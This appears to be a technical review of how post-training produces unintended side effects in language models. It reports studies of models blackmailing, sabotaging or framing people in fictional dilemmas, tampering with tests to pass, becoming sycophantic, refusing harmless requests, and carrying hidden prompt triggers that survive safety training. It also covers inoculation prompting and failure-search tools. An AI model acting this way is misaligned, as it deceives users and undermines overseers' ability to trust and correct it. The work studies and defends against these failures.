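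Related work suggests that the reason a model is given for a narrow behaviour affects how that behaviour generalises. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* (2026) describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in which two identical models read different explanations for the same cheese preferences, then learned those preferences. The model whose documents attributed the preferences to patriotic American values went on to favour pro-American policy positions, while the one whose documents attributed them to affordability preferred accessible products in art and fashion. This effect didn't occur when values and behaviour merely appeared together in the documents, without one being presented as the result of the other.

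All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they show one way a narrow change could spread but don't show that reward has this effect. In reward training, a model must first produce some rubber-duck answers itself instead of imitating examples. Those answers may already come from the character that has both traits, which could make the link between the traits stronger, but Hahm and colleagues didn't test this.

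### Warmth and agreement

Some traits are already linked in human conversation, so no one has to invent documents to link them. For example, people who want to be kind often soften the truth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether language models inherit this tendency. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies.

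The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points after allowing for differences between models and tasks. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. Agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs is called sycophancy.

Several checks support warmth as the cause. Three models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as before or better, so fine-tuning in itself was not the cause. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models' scores on school maths problems and a broad multiple-choice test hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the latter. The models had evidently kept most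 of their knowledge but used it differently in conversation.

Sycophancy explains only part of the extra error. The warm models made 7.4 points more mistakes even when users expressed no belief, and a user's wrong suggestion added only about 3.6 points to the gap. The side effect is also more closely related to the training than it first appears, because the warm style deliberately included "validating language", and agreeing with a mistaken user is an extreme form of validation. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, so they could have missed a few rewrites that softened the facts.

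Ibrahim and colleagues used no reward either, but they suggest how reward could produce the same result. If the people who compare replies prefer warmth to correctness when the two conflict, a reward model will learn that preference, and training will accidentally reward sycophancy. If they favour warmth only when it doesn't reduce accuracy, any sycophancy would have to come from the association between warmth and sycophancy. Researchers can't tell which of these happened just by observing that a finished chatbot agrees too readily.

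### Good conduct can spread too

If training strengthens whole characters, it should be able to strengthen a good one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at Anthropic. The main tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

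Fine-tuning the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate dropped to about 3% when the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice. Examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice did equally well with about a tenth as much text, even though they looked much less like the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of its conduct, where models trained on imitations of the test improved much less.

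That comparison fits the idea of a character fairly well. Many kinds of character could refuse to blackmail someone in one kind of story, including a devious one that has recognised the story. Fewer could write a page of careful advice about someone else's dilemma. But the advice data also differed in quality, which had a large effect. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct rose to 19%, almost as high as before training.

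Kutasov and colleagues also used reinforcement, rewarding a model for responding well to harmful requests in ordinary chats. This improved its conduct in the dilemmas, where the model acted on its own. The improvement was faster when some of the chats also listed software tools, even though the tools were no use for the request. So rewarding good conduct in some situations can improve conduct in others that were never rewarded. Listing the tools probably helped because it made the chats more like the dilemmas, which would fit the finding that habits spread more easily between prompts the model represents similarly.

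Misconduct seen after reward training can be something that the training failed to remove. An earlier Claude model resorted to blackmail in such tests. Kutasov and colleagues concluded, partly because conduct had improved during reward training, that the reward had not accidentally encouraged the blackmail. In their view, the earlier safety training had consisted mostly of chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what its first training had taught it about AI in fiction.

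Reports disagree about how durable these effects are. In one of Anthropic's experiments, documents about Claude's principles combined with stories of well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to vanish after the model was trained to reason. It also reports that aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on realistic tests of chat and agents. Differences in the later training may explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic's was meant to make the model less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while training in reasoning may have done nothing to preserve what the documents taught.

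Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the disappointing results of training on imitations of the test, but is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the character explanation, in which any clear example of good or bad conduct should shift all of a model's other behaviour. Models trained on Anthropic's principles also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, which would be odd if training had selected one consistent character.

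### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

The character explanation suggests an unusual precaution, which researchers call inoculation prompting. If rewarding cheating leads to wider misconduct because cheating is a sign of dishonesty, developers could tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. With that permission, an honest character would cheat too, so rewarding the cheating would no longer favour a dishonest one. Developers leave the permission out after training.

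The invented figures from earlier can illustrate why giving permission might work. Suppose the careful character cheats 90% of the time when permitted, and the dishonest one 95%. After training, the dishonest character's weight rises only from 2% to 2.1%, and misconduct elsewhere stays at about 0.5%. The model still learns to cheat, but the two characters cheat at such similar rates that cheating is almost no evidence of which one is acting.

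According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. In a less encouraging reproduction, Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times, with prompts that ranged from forbidding cheating to requesting it. The model learned to cheat every time, and did so sooner when the prompt asked for it. But the highest rates of blaming a colleague came with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce such misconduct. This is weak evidence against the method, because each prompt had only one run and a KL penalty may have kept misconduct low throughout, but it does show that the benefit isn't automatic.

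Inoculation can also limit the cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models worked on number puzzles whose tests they could tamper with. During training, a sentence in the prompt hinted at this loophole, and the models exploited it nearly every time. They almost stopped when the sentence was removed. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and was not deeply ingrained in the model.

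The main objection to inoculation is that the model learns to cheat in response to a certain sentence, and similar sentences may also set it off. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such triggers after supervised fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies in that format. When they trained it with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so once the prompt was removed, but restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Other prompts also triggered the behaviour in some of the models, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The wording of the inoculation prompt matters, since a different one left far fewer triggers.

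Two familiar precautions, mixing good examples into the training data and training on them afterwards, can leave the same kind of gap. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with four times as many good chats, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format the answer as a line of code, the rate was 22.3%. Training on 10,000 good chats after the insecure code worked better. It reduced the rate with the formatting prompt to 0.41%, though this was still several times the rate without the prompt. In both cases, a developer who tested the model only without the formatting prompt would have seen almost no misaligned answers.

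Such triggers may be less common after reinforcement, because a model trained by reward learns from its own responses and often writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated these two features in separate experiments. They first trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers, then used the same prompt with questions that weren't trivia. The model gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. In a similar experiment, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's answers. The rate was 3.1% when the answers included that model's reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it. An earlier set of answers, produced without any reasoning, had led to a rate of 18.4%.

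Neither experiment used a reward. The closest evidence from reinforcement training comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave their cheating models further safety training based on ordinary chats. The misconduct disappeared on tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

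## What experiments can show that the reward caused the change?

Suppose a model hedges in 20% of its maths answers before reward training and in 30% afterwards. The increase may have come from the reward, from repeating the same prompts many times, or from partly random changes to the weights during training. To find out, researchers train another copy of the original model, changing only the reward, and check whether it hedges more too. The explanations they can rule out depend on what they replace the reward with.

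### Scores that carry no information

The simplest replacement for the real reward is a coin toss that scores each response 1 or 0, while the prompts, the algorithm and the number of updates stay the same. If a change appears just as strongly under these random scores, it can't depend on what the real reward favoured.

Training with random scores can substantially improve a model's results, even though r − b is zero on average for every response, so the pushes up and down should roughly cancel. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, before training. Training with correct scores added 29.1 percentage points, and training with random scores added 21.4.

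The model often works through problems in Python code, although it can't run the code. Nobody scored this habit, but the share of answers containing code also rose during training, from 65% to about 90% or more, even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. Someone who had trained only with rewards for correct answers would naturally have concluded that code became more common because it accompanied right answers.

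The increased use of code can't explain the whole gain in accuracy. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, increasing the share with code from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Even with code in every answer, the score would have been 60.9%, about ten points below the level the model reached. Either the answers improved, or the model began to use code on the problems where it helped most.

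Researchers disagree about why random scores have any effect. GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 60% can rise to 72%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore strengthens habits that were already common. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated an upper bound on how much clipping can contribute under random scores, and concluded that the contribution is too small to teach the model anything useful. But they found that clipping makes a model's output less varied, so a loss of variety after reward training may have nothing to do with what the reward favoured.

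Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not in a Llama model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Memorisation probably accounts for some of the gain, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems.

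Mao and colleagues tested whether the starting model matters by taking two versions of OLMo 2 saved at nearby points in its original training. They trained both versions on the same responses with the same random scores, using 16 runs for each combination.

| Responses written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
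| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of responses, so the difference must come from which model was trained. The earlier version gained 79.5 points on average with correct scores, compared with 4.3 in ordinary training with random scores, so nearly all of its improvement depended on information in the reward, while most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's did not.

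The choice of training prompts also affects the result. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random scores on either 100 maths prompts or 10,000 varied conversations, and tracked its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next token is. On the maths prompts, entropy stayed low and accuracy rose. On the varied prompts, entropy jumped at the first update and stayed high, while accuracy barely improved on one maths test and fell on another. OLMo 3 also became slightly more predictable in the narrow run that made it worse at maths. Narrow training seems to strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, which helps only if those tendencies are good. When OLMo 3 collapsed on broad prompts, its entropy rose as much on unseen prompts as on those used in training.

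Clay and colleagues suggest that common responses benefit because random scores reward them more often. But random scores also penalise them more often, so more frequent reward can't be the full mechanism when the algorithm subtracts a group average.

Even the instructions in a prompt can determine the result. Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens and trained a model with random scores. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. A random-score run is therefore informative only if it uses the same starting model and prompts as the run it checks.

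### Two copies with the same rewards

Random scores also change the amount and timing of the reward a model receives. With correct scores, a model receives more reward as it improves, and it stops learning from a prompt once every answer in the group is right. Random scores continue to differ within groups, so they keep changing the model until training ends. A yoked control avoids this problem by giving a second learner the same rewards as the first, in the same order, regardless of what the second learner does.

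In the best-known version, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs identical electric shocks, which only one dog in each pair could end by pressing a panel. Most of the other (yoked) dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. Russell Church had already pointed out in 1964 that yoked animals are not a perfectly fair comparison, because the two animals differ and the behaviour of the one in control determines when every shock ends. Testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias. The design suits models better than animals because two copies of a model start out identical.

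Schulz used pairs of copies of a small Qwen model that played a text game, answering A or B on each of two turns. All the copies had already learned to answer BA (B on the first turn, A on the second). In each pair, the contingent copy had a 90% chance of a reward after answering BA and a 10% chance after any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same rewards as the contingent copy, regardless of its own answers. After 64 updates, Schulz trained both copies on a new version of the game with different letters and measured how quickly they learned each of the four sequences.

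The contingent copies improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 points on a scale where 100 is a full reward. Practice at the rewarded sequence can't explain all of this, because the contingent copies also improved faster on the equivalents of AA and BB, which the earlier training had never favoured. They started slightly behind on these but were about 10 and 12 points ahead after four updates. Both groups ended at the same level, so the earlier training affected only how fast they learned. In a replication with other starting models, the advantage was close to zero for the reverse sequence, AB, which every copy had kept practising in a separate game.

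The twins received the same rewards but behaved differently. The contingent copies answered BA in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and AA in 23, while the yoked copies answered BA in 634 and AA in 2,369. Schulz had also subtracted 0.2 from every copy's score for starting with B, to imitate the effort of pressing the panel. This penalty was the only part of the yoked copies' score that depended on their answers, so they learned to avoid it. AA was therefore a scored behaviour, and the difference shouldn't be attributed to uncontrollable reward. Anyone using a yoked control needs to check for leftover incentives of this kind.

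A difference between twins could mean that control over the rewards helped one copy or that the lack of control harmed the other. Schulz therefore trained reference copies that practised only the separate game, with no reward. The yoked copies learned the new task about as fast as these, while the contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. Another set imitated the contingent copies' answers without receiving their rewards and gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, so most of the benefit came from practising the answers that the reward had encouraged.

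In a second experiment, Schulz wrote the answers in advance, so both twins trained on identical text. Each update used eight answers, two of which were BA, and two of the eight received a reward. With the average of the other seven as the baseline, r − b is 6/7 for a rewarded answer and −2/7 for an unrewarded one. In the contingent copy, both rewards went to BA, so every update pushed towards BA by a total of 12/7. In the other copy, the rewards fell on two answers at random, so each answer's average push was:

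(2/8) · (6/7) − (6/8) · (2/7) = 0

The contingent copies then learned a different, three-turn game faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points. This rules out a difference in the answers practised as the cause. It doesn't show whether rewards have to follow the answers or whether any training that keeps pushing in one direction would have the same effect. Schulz also names this as an open question.

No reward depended on how fast the copies would learn a later task, so the advantage is a side effect. The experiment used small models playing artificial games, and it doesn't show that vocabulary, length or tone would respond in the same way. But researchers could use the same design to test those features by comparing twins' replies at the end of reward training.

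### Learning the same thing by imitation

A side effect may result from learning the target behaviour, whatever the training method. To test this, researchers can train another copy of the model to perform the same behaviour using supervised fine-tuning. Both copies need to perform it equally well, because a model that hasn't learned the new behaviour usually hasn't lost any earlier abilities.

To deal with this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reward training and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, under different settings. They then compared each method's best results on older tasks at each level of performance on the new task. They trained a small Qwen model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. The gap in forgetting between the two methods was largest in maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses on other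 tasks.

The two methods differ in more than the reward. In reward training, the model learns from its own responses, and training also pushes down the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences on the science task with four methods:

| | Learns only from good answers | Also pushes down bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own responses | REINFORCE with scores of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
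| Responses from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, a preference method |

Both methods that used the model's own responses preserved earlier abilities better than either method that used outside responses. Training the model to make bad answers less likely made little difference. REINFORCE without a baseline, with rewards of only 1 or 0, amounts to repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers. The apparent advantage of reward over imitation therefore came mostly from training on the model's own responses. Consistent with this, a model that imitated a reward-trained model's answers kept its old abilities about as well as that model had. A fair supervised comparison should use such answers, as Schulz's did, because training on another writer's text also teaches the model that writer's habits.

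Technical settings can also create a false difference. Earlier work had reported that reward training changes only a few of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this result to a low-precision number format that rounded small changes away. In a more precise format, performance was the same but the changes were no longer confined to a few weights.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 published models with the versions they started from. Forgetting was usually low to moderate, and it looked similar enough after reward training and supervised fine-tuning that the researchers didn't separate the two. This isn't strong evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues' findings, because the published models differed in their data, developers and success at the new task. For example, the reward-trained model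 Intellect-2 forgot almost nothing, but it had also hardly improved at maths.

Their more useful contribution here is to count individual questions. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after training. The average hasn't changed, but 120 right answers may have become wrong and 120 wrong answers right. Some of these changes come from guessing. If the model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, and a is its accuracy on questions with k options, the share it gets right by luck is:

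(1 − a) / (k − 1) = 0.4 / 3 = 13.3%

Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of answers that the model guessed correctly before training, about 13.3%, by the share of wrong answers after training, 40%. They estimate that chance alone would turn 5.3% of all answers from right to wrong. But if the model still doesn't know the answers to the questions it guessed correctly, it will get three quarters of them wrong next time, which raises the estimate to 10%. Chance would then explain 100 of the 120 losses instead of 53. A more direct check is to run the untrained model twice and count how many answers change.

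An answer may also be marked wrong because its format has changed. Harmon and colleagues found models that placed the answer inside program code or replied with a number when the test required a letter. Such changes are real side effects, but they don't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

### Rewarding something else

Random scores don't consistently reward any behaviour, so they can't show whether a side effect depends on the particular behaviour rewarded or would follow from rewarding any behaviour. To find out, researchers need to reward another, similar behaviour, using the same model and prompts. Suppose hedging rises from 20% to 30% when right answers are rewarded, and from 20% to 28% when ending each answer with a complete sentence is rewarded. Then only two percentage points of the increase are specific to rewarding right answers.

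Hahm and colleagues tested for selectivity in their work on behavioural couplings by fine-tuning models on traits that the documents had not paired with the second trait.

The nearest example in reward training is the set of other rewards that Shao and colleagues tried. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for particular wrong answers improved its accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding it for putting anything in an answer box improved it by 13.8. Code also became more common under these rewards, so the increase wasn't specific to one reward. In OLMo 2, by contrast, only rewards for right answers produced large gains in accuracy. The alternative rewards weren't perfect controls, since the answer-box reward could also have taught the model to finish its solutions and present them in a form that could be graded.

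An alternative target should be about as hard to learn as the original, and the untrained model should produce it about as often. Otherwise one copy of the model may receive hardly any reward and change less for that reason. It also helps to choose a target that should have a different side effect. If rewarding short answers makes greetings rarer, rewarding long answers should make them more common or have no effect on them. A decline under both would suggest that any training on those prompts makes greetings rarer.

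### How many replies, and how many runs?

Even with good controls, a researcher who measures many features will find some differences that are due to chance. If training affected none of 200 unscored features, testing each at the 5% level would still give about ten false positives on average. Features such as length and number of hedges tend to vary together, so the false positives may come in clusters, and one comparison might produce none while another produces thirty.

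Rare behaviours also require many replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% level, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires roughly 2,300 replies per group. If the researcher tests 200 features and divides the 5% significance level by 200 to limit false alarms, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.66, and each group needs about 6,000 replies.

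Testing more replies can't make up for too few training runs. When Mao and colleagues gave random rewards to the later version of OLMo 2 in ordinary training, its accuracy rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs. But four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four averaged at most about 17%. A researcher with only one run could have reported either a large effect or almost none.

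If the true rate of a behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, then the average over R runs, with n replies from each, has a standard error of:

√[ s²/R + p(1 − p)/(R · n) ]

Suppose a behaviour appears in 2% of replies on average, and its rate has a standard deviation of half a percentage point between runs. An estimate from 2,300 replies in a single run then has a standard error of 0.58 points. Collecting ten times as many replies from that run reduces the error only to 0.51 points, while dividing the original 2,300 replies among eight runs reduces it to 0.34.

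The number of runs also limits how strong the evidence can be. Schulz tested whether the contingent copies' advantage could be due to chance by reversing the sign of each pair's difference in every possible combination. With eight pairs there are 256 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078, which the first experiment gave. That is convincing for one outcome chosen in advance. For 200 features, the corrected threshold is 0.00025, which this test can't reach with fewer than 13 pairs, however large the effect.

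### An illustrative design

The following hypothetical experiment, with invented figures, shows how these controls could work together. It adapts the studies of interresponse times by rewarding one range of gaps between two uses of a marker word.

Each prompt is the opening of an essay and ends with the word "however". The model continues until it writes "however" again or reaches 200 words. A gap of 41 to 60 words between the two uses scores 1, and any other gap scores 0. Because each response contains only one gap, the model can't earn more by using the word repeatedly. If a program instead rewarded whole essays for containing a gap of the right length, every extra "however" would be another chance to score, so the program would accidentally reward using the word more often.

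Gaps of 10 and 150 words both score zero, so any change in their relative frequency is unrewarded. If the untrained model has a 1% chance of writing "however" at each word, about 12% of its gaps fall in the rewarded band, which gives it enough successes to learn from.

| Copy | Training | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Reward for gaps of 41–60 words | |
| Yoked | The target copy's scores in the same order, whatever its own gaps | The amount and timing of reward |
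| Imitation | Supervised fine-tuning on the target copy's successful responses | Learning the target by any method |
| Other target | Reward for gaps of 81–100 words | Training towards any consistent target |
| Untrained | None | Differences between samples from the same model |

The researchers would record gaps of every length. For each band of lengths, they would calculate the figure per opportunity, as Anger did for waiting times. Suppose they found the following:

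| Gap in words | Untrained | Yoked | 41–60 rewarded | 81–100 rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 21–40 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 41–60 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 61–80 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 81–100 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

The yoked copy uses "however" slightly more readily at every length, which can't be due to a reward for particular gaps. Beyond 60 words, the target copy matches the yoked copy, so the reward for gaps of 41 to 60 words has had no visible effect there. Raw counts would be misleading here, as with waiting times. Out of 1,000 gaps, the number between 61 and 80 words falls from 99 in the untrained copy to 31 in the target copy.

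The most informative values are just below each rewarded band. They are slightly raised at 21–40 words in the target copy and at 61–80 words in the copy with the other target. A small increase that moves with the rewarded band is good evidence of response induction, as with the pigeons that pecked a little too early. If the imitation copy showed the same pattern as the target copy, learning the rewarded gap would be enough to produce the increase, even without a reward.

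To distinguish 0.25 from the yoked copy's 0.22, the researchers would need about 3,100 gaps of more than 20 words from each copy. Only 78% of the yoked copy's gaps are that long, so it would have to produce about 4,000 in total. Later bands would require more gaps. Only 14% of the target copy's gaps exceed 60 words, so it would have to produce about 11,000 to distinguish 0.22 from 0.18 there. The researchers would also repeat the full set of copies at least eight times. Eight sets can reach the significance threshold of 0.01, which is corrected for testing five bands chosen in advance.

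The distribution of gaps still wouldn't show how a copy produces them. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems with the same score can behave quite differently, so tests should examine the behaviour itself. One copy might track how many words it has written, while another might always write three sentences before the next "however". Prompts that call for very short sentences would distinguish them, because the second copy would use "however" too soon while the first would still produce gaps of 41 to 60 words.

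## How can a change be found when nobody knows what to look for?

An experiment can show whether a reward changed how often a model writes "however", but only if someone thinks to count the word. OpenAI compared responses with and without creature words only after a researcher noticed the model mentioning goblins. Developers who want to find side effects sooner can search a finished model for odd behaviour, compare versions from before and after a stage of training, or examine the preferences behind the reward before training starts.

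### Searching for failures

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search called SURF. The user describes a type of failure, such as wrongly contradicting the person asking, and SURF looks for prompts that produce it. It needs only the model's replies to prompts, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

SURF builds its prompts from attributes, which are short descriptions such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The model under test replies, and another language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF saves the highest-scoring examples so far and gives each attribute a the weight:

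w(a) = Σ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ]

The sum is over the saved examples, where sⱼ is the score of example j, and 1[a ∈ Aⱼ] is 1 if its prompt used attribute a and 0 if not. In the next round, SURF draws attributes in proportion to their weights. Suppose it has saved three examples, with scores of 90, 80 and 40. If the first two prompts require a yes-or-no answer, that attribute has a weight of 170. If the last two mention physics, that attribute has a weight of 120. Yes-or-no questions will be more common in the next round than questions about physics.

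Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 searches in parallel, because different searches tended to converge on different attributes. The table shows how many of the 75 final outputs were real failures for some models from 2025 and for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Uses code unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
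| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 47% |

These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search discards nearly everything that doesn't fail. Fifteen searches of ten rounds each try 54,000 prompts, so a model that failed on only one in 500 would still produce 108 failures, more than enough to fill all 75 places. The 52% for Haiku means that the search ended with 39 clear cases of wrongful contradiction out of 75. A low figure doesn't prove good behaviour, since the search may have worked less well on that model. The attributes came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may have made its failures easier to find.

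To check that the failures weren't flukes, the researchers reworded the top prompts 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. The failures typically recurred in tens of per cent of replies, except for unnecessary mathematics, which the search rarely found. Rewording the prompts made little difference on average.

Some failures still depended on small differences in wording. Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" It also always rejected "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Few people would think to test these wordings separately. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the failures SURF found in Claude models much rarer, so testing without those prompts overstates how often users of Anthropic's own app would see them.

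SURF finds failures, whether or not training caused them. Developers would have to give the same prompts to an earlier version of the model to learn whether a failure was new. Murray and colleagues also searched only single replies, so they would have missed problems that develop over a conversation.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

A companion tool, TURF, starts from a failing reply and looks for its source in the training data. Beforehand, a language model describes every training prompt and every training response with ten attributes each, and the software sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. TURF then works as follows:

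1. One language model describes the failing reply without knowing which rule it broke, and another picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of these, the software retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs among those training examples.
4. It reports the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count as the likely trigger.

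Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with computer code. TURF traced this to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", which had a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one programming dataset. But TURF doesn't compare its counts with how common each attribute is overall. An attribute found in 80% of all prompts would have a count of about 800 by chance, so a high count only suggests a cause.

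Murray and colleagues also tested whether training examples had caused Tülu 3 to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The suspected examples, about 250 in total, corrected false premises in the same format, such as the one in a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The researchers trained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true premises. Both changes made the models deny true facts less often, and the models still rejected more than 90% of false premises.

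All these examples came from supervised fine-tuning, although Tülu 3 had since been through preference training and reinforcement learning. Blaming the reward would have been a mistake, as it would with the character names that models reuse in stories. For example, a maths dataset had taught Tülu 3 to write code for an algebra program that it couldn't run, especially when the question contained LaTeX, a typesetting language. Adding LaTeX to other maths questions increased this habit by 50% and lowered accuracy, because the model often invented wrong results. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers should have discouraged the habit, but the habit survived.

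Later training strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern. TURF searched only the supervised data, so it couldn't have found a cause in the preferences or rewards. Its results therefore don't show what proportion of such habits come from imitation.

### Comparing a model before and after training

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) searched preference data for the causes of changes in a model's behaviour. They studied OLMo 2, whose developers released its 378,341 preference pairs and the versions from before and after preference training. That training had introduced an odd weakness. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri is a researcher, gives an example in its account of the work, which has the same title. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When "(no more than 50 words)"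 was added to the end of the request, the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied in 95% of its replies.

The method uses activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Let ā(p, r) be the average activation over response r to prompt p, always measured in the earlier version. Xiao and Aranguri calculate two kinds of vector:

behaviour vector = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

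pair vector = ā(q, accepted response) − ā(q, rejected response)

Here r₀ and r₁ are the earlier and later versions' replies to a test prompt p, and q is a training prompt. If the two vectors point in similar directions, training on that pair probably pushed the model towards the new behaviour. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, on a scale from −1 to 1. With a behaviour vector of (3, 1), a pair vector of (2, 1) scores 0.99 and one of (−1, 3) scores zero.

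Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors for 150 prompts that triggered the weakness, then ranked every training pair by its similarity to that average. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded the responses, so its grades had in effect rewarded compliance by accident. The researchers then changed the data, retrained the model and tested it on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions.

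| Change to the preference data | Harmful replies | Same change to random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | |
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 1.66% | 4.96% |
| Remove all pairs involving four source models | 1.17% | not reported |

These changes reduced harmful replies by 63%, 78% and about 85%. The comparison with random pairs is good evidence that the ranking found real causes. However, swapping labels at random also cut harmful replies by about a third, so some of the benefit of swapping may come from weakening preference training in general. Swapping lowered the score on school maths problems from 72.5% to about 68%, but removing pairs did not lower it.

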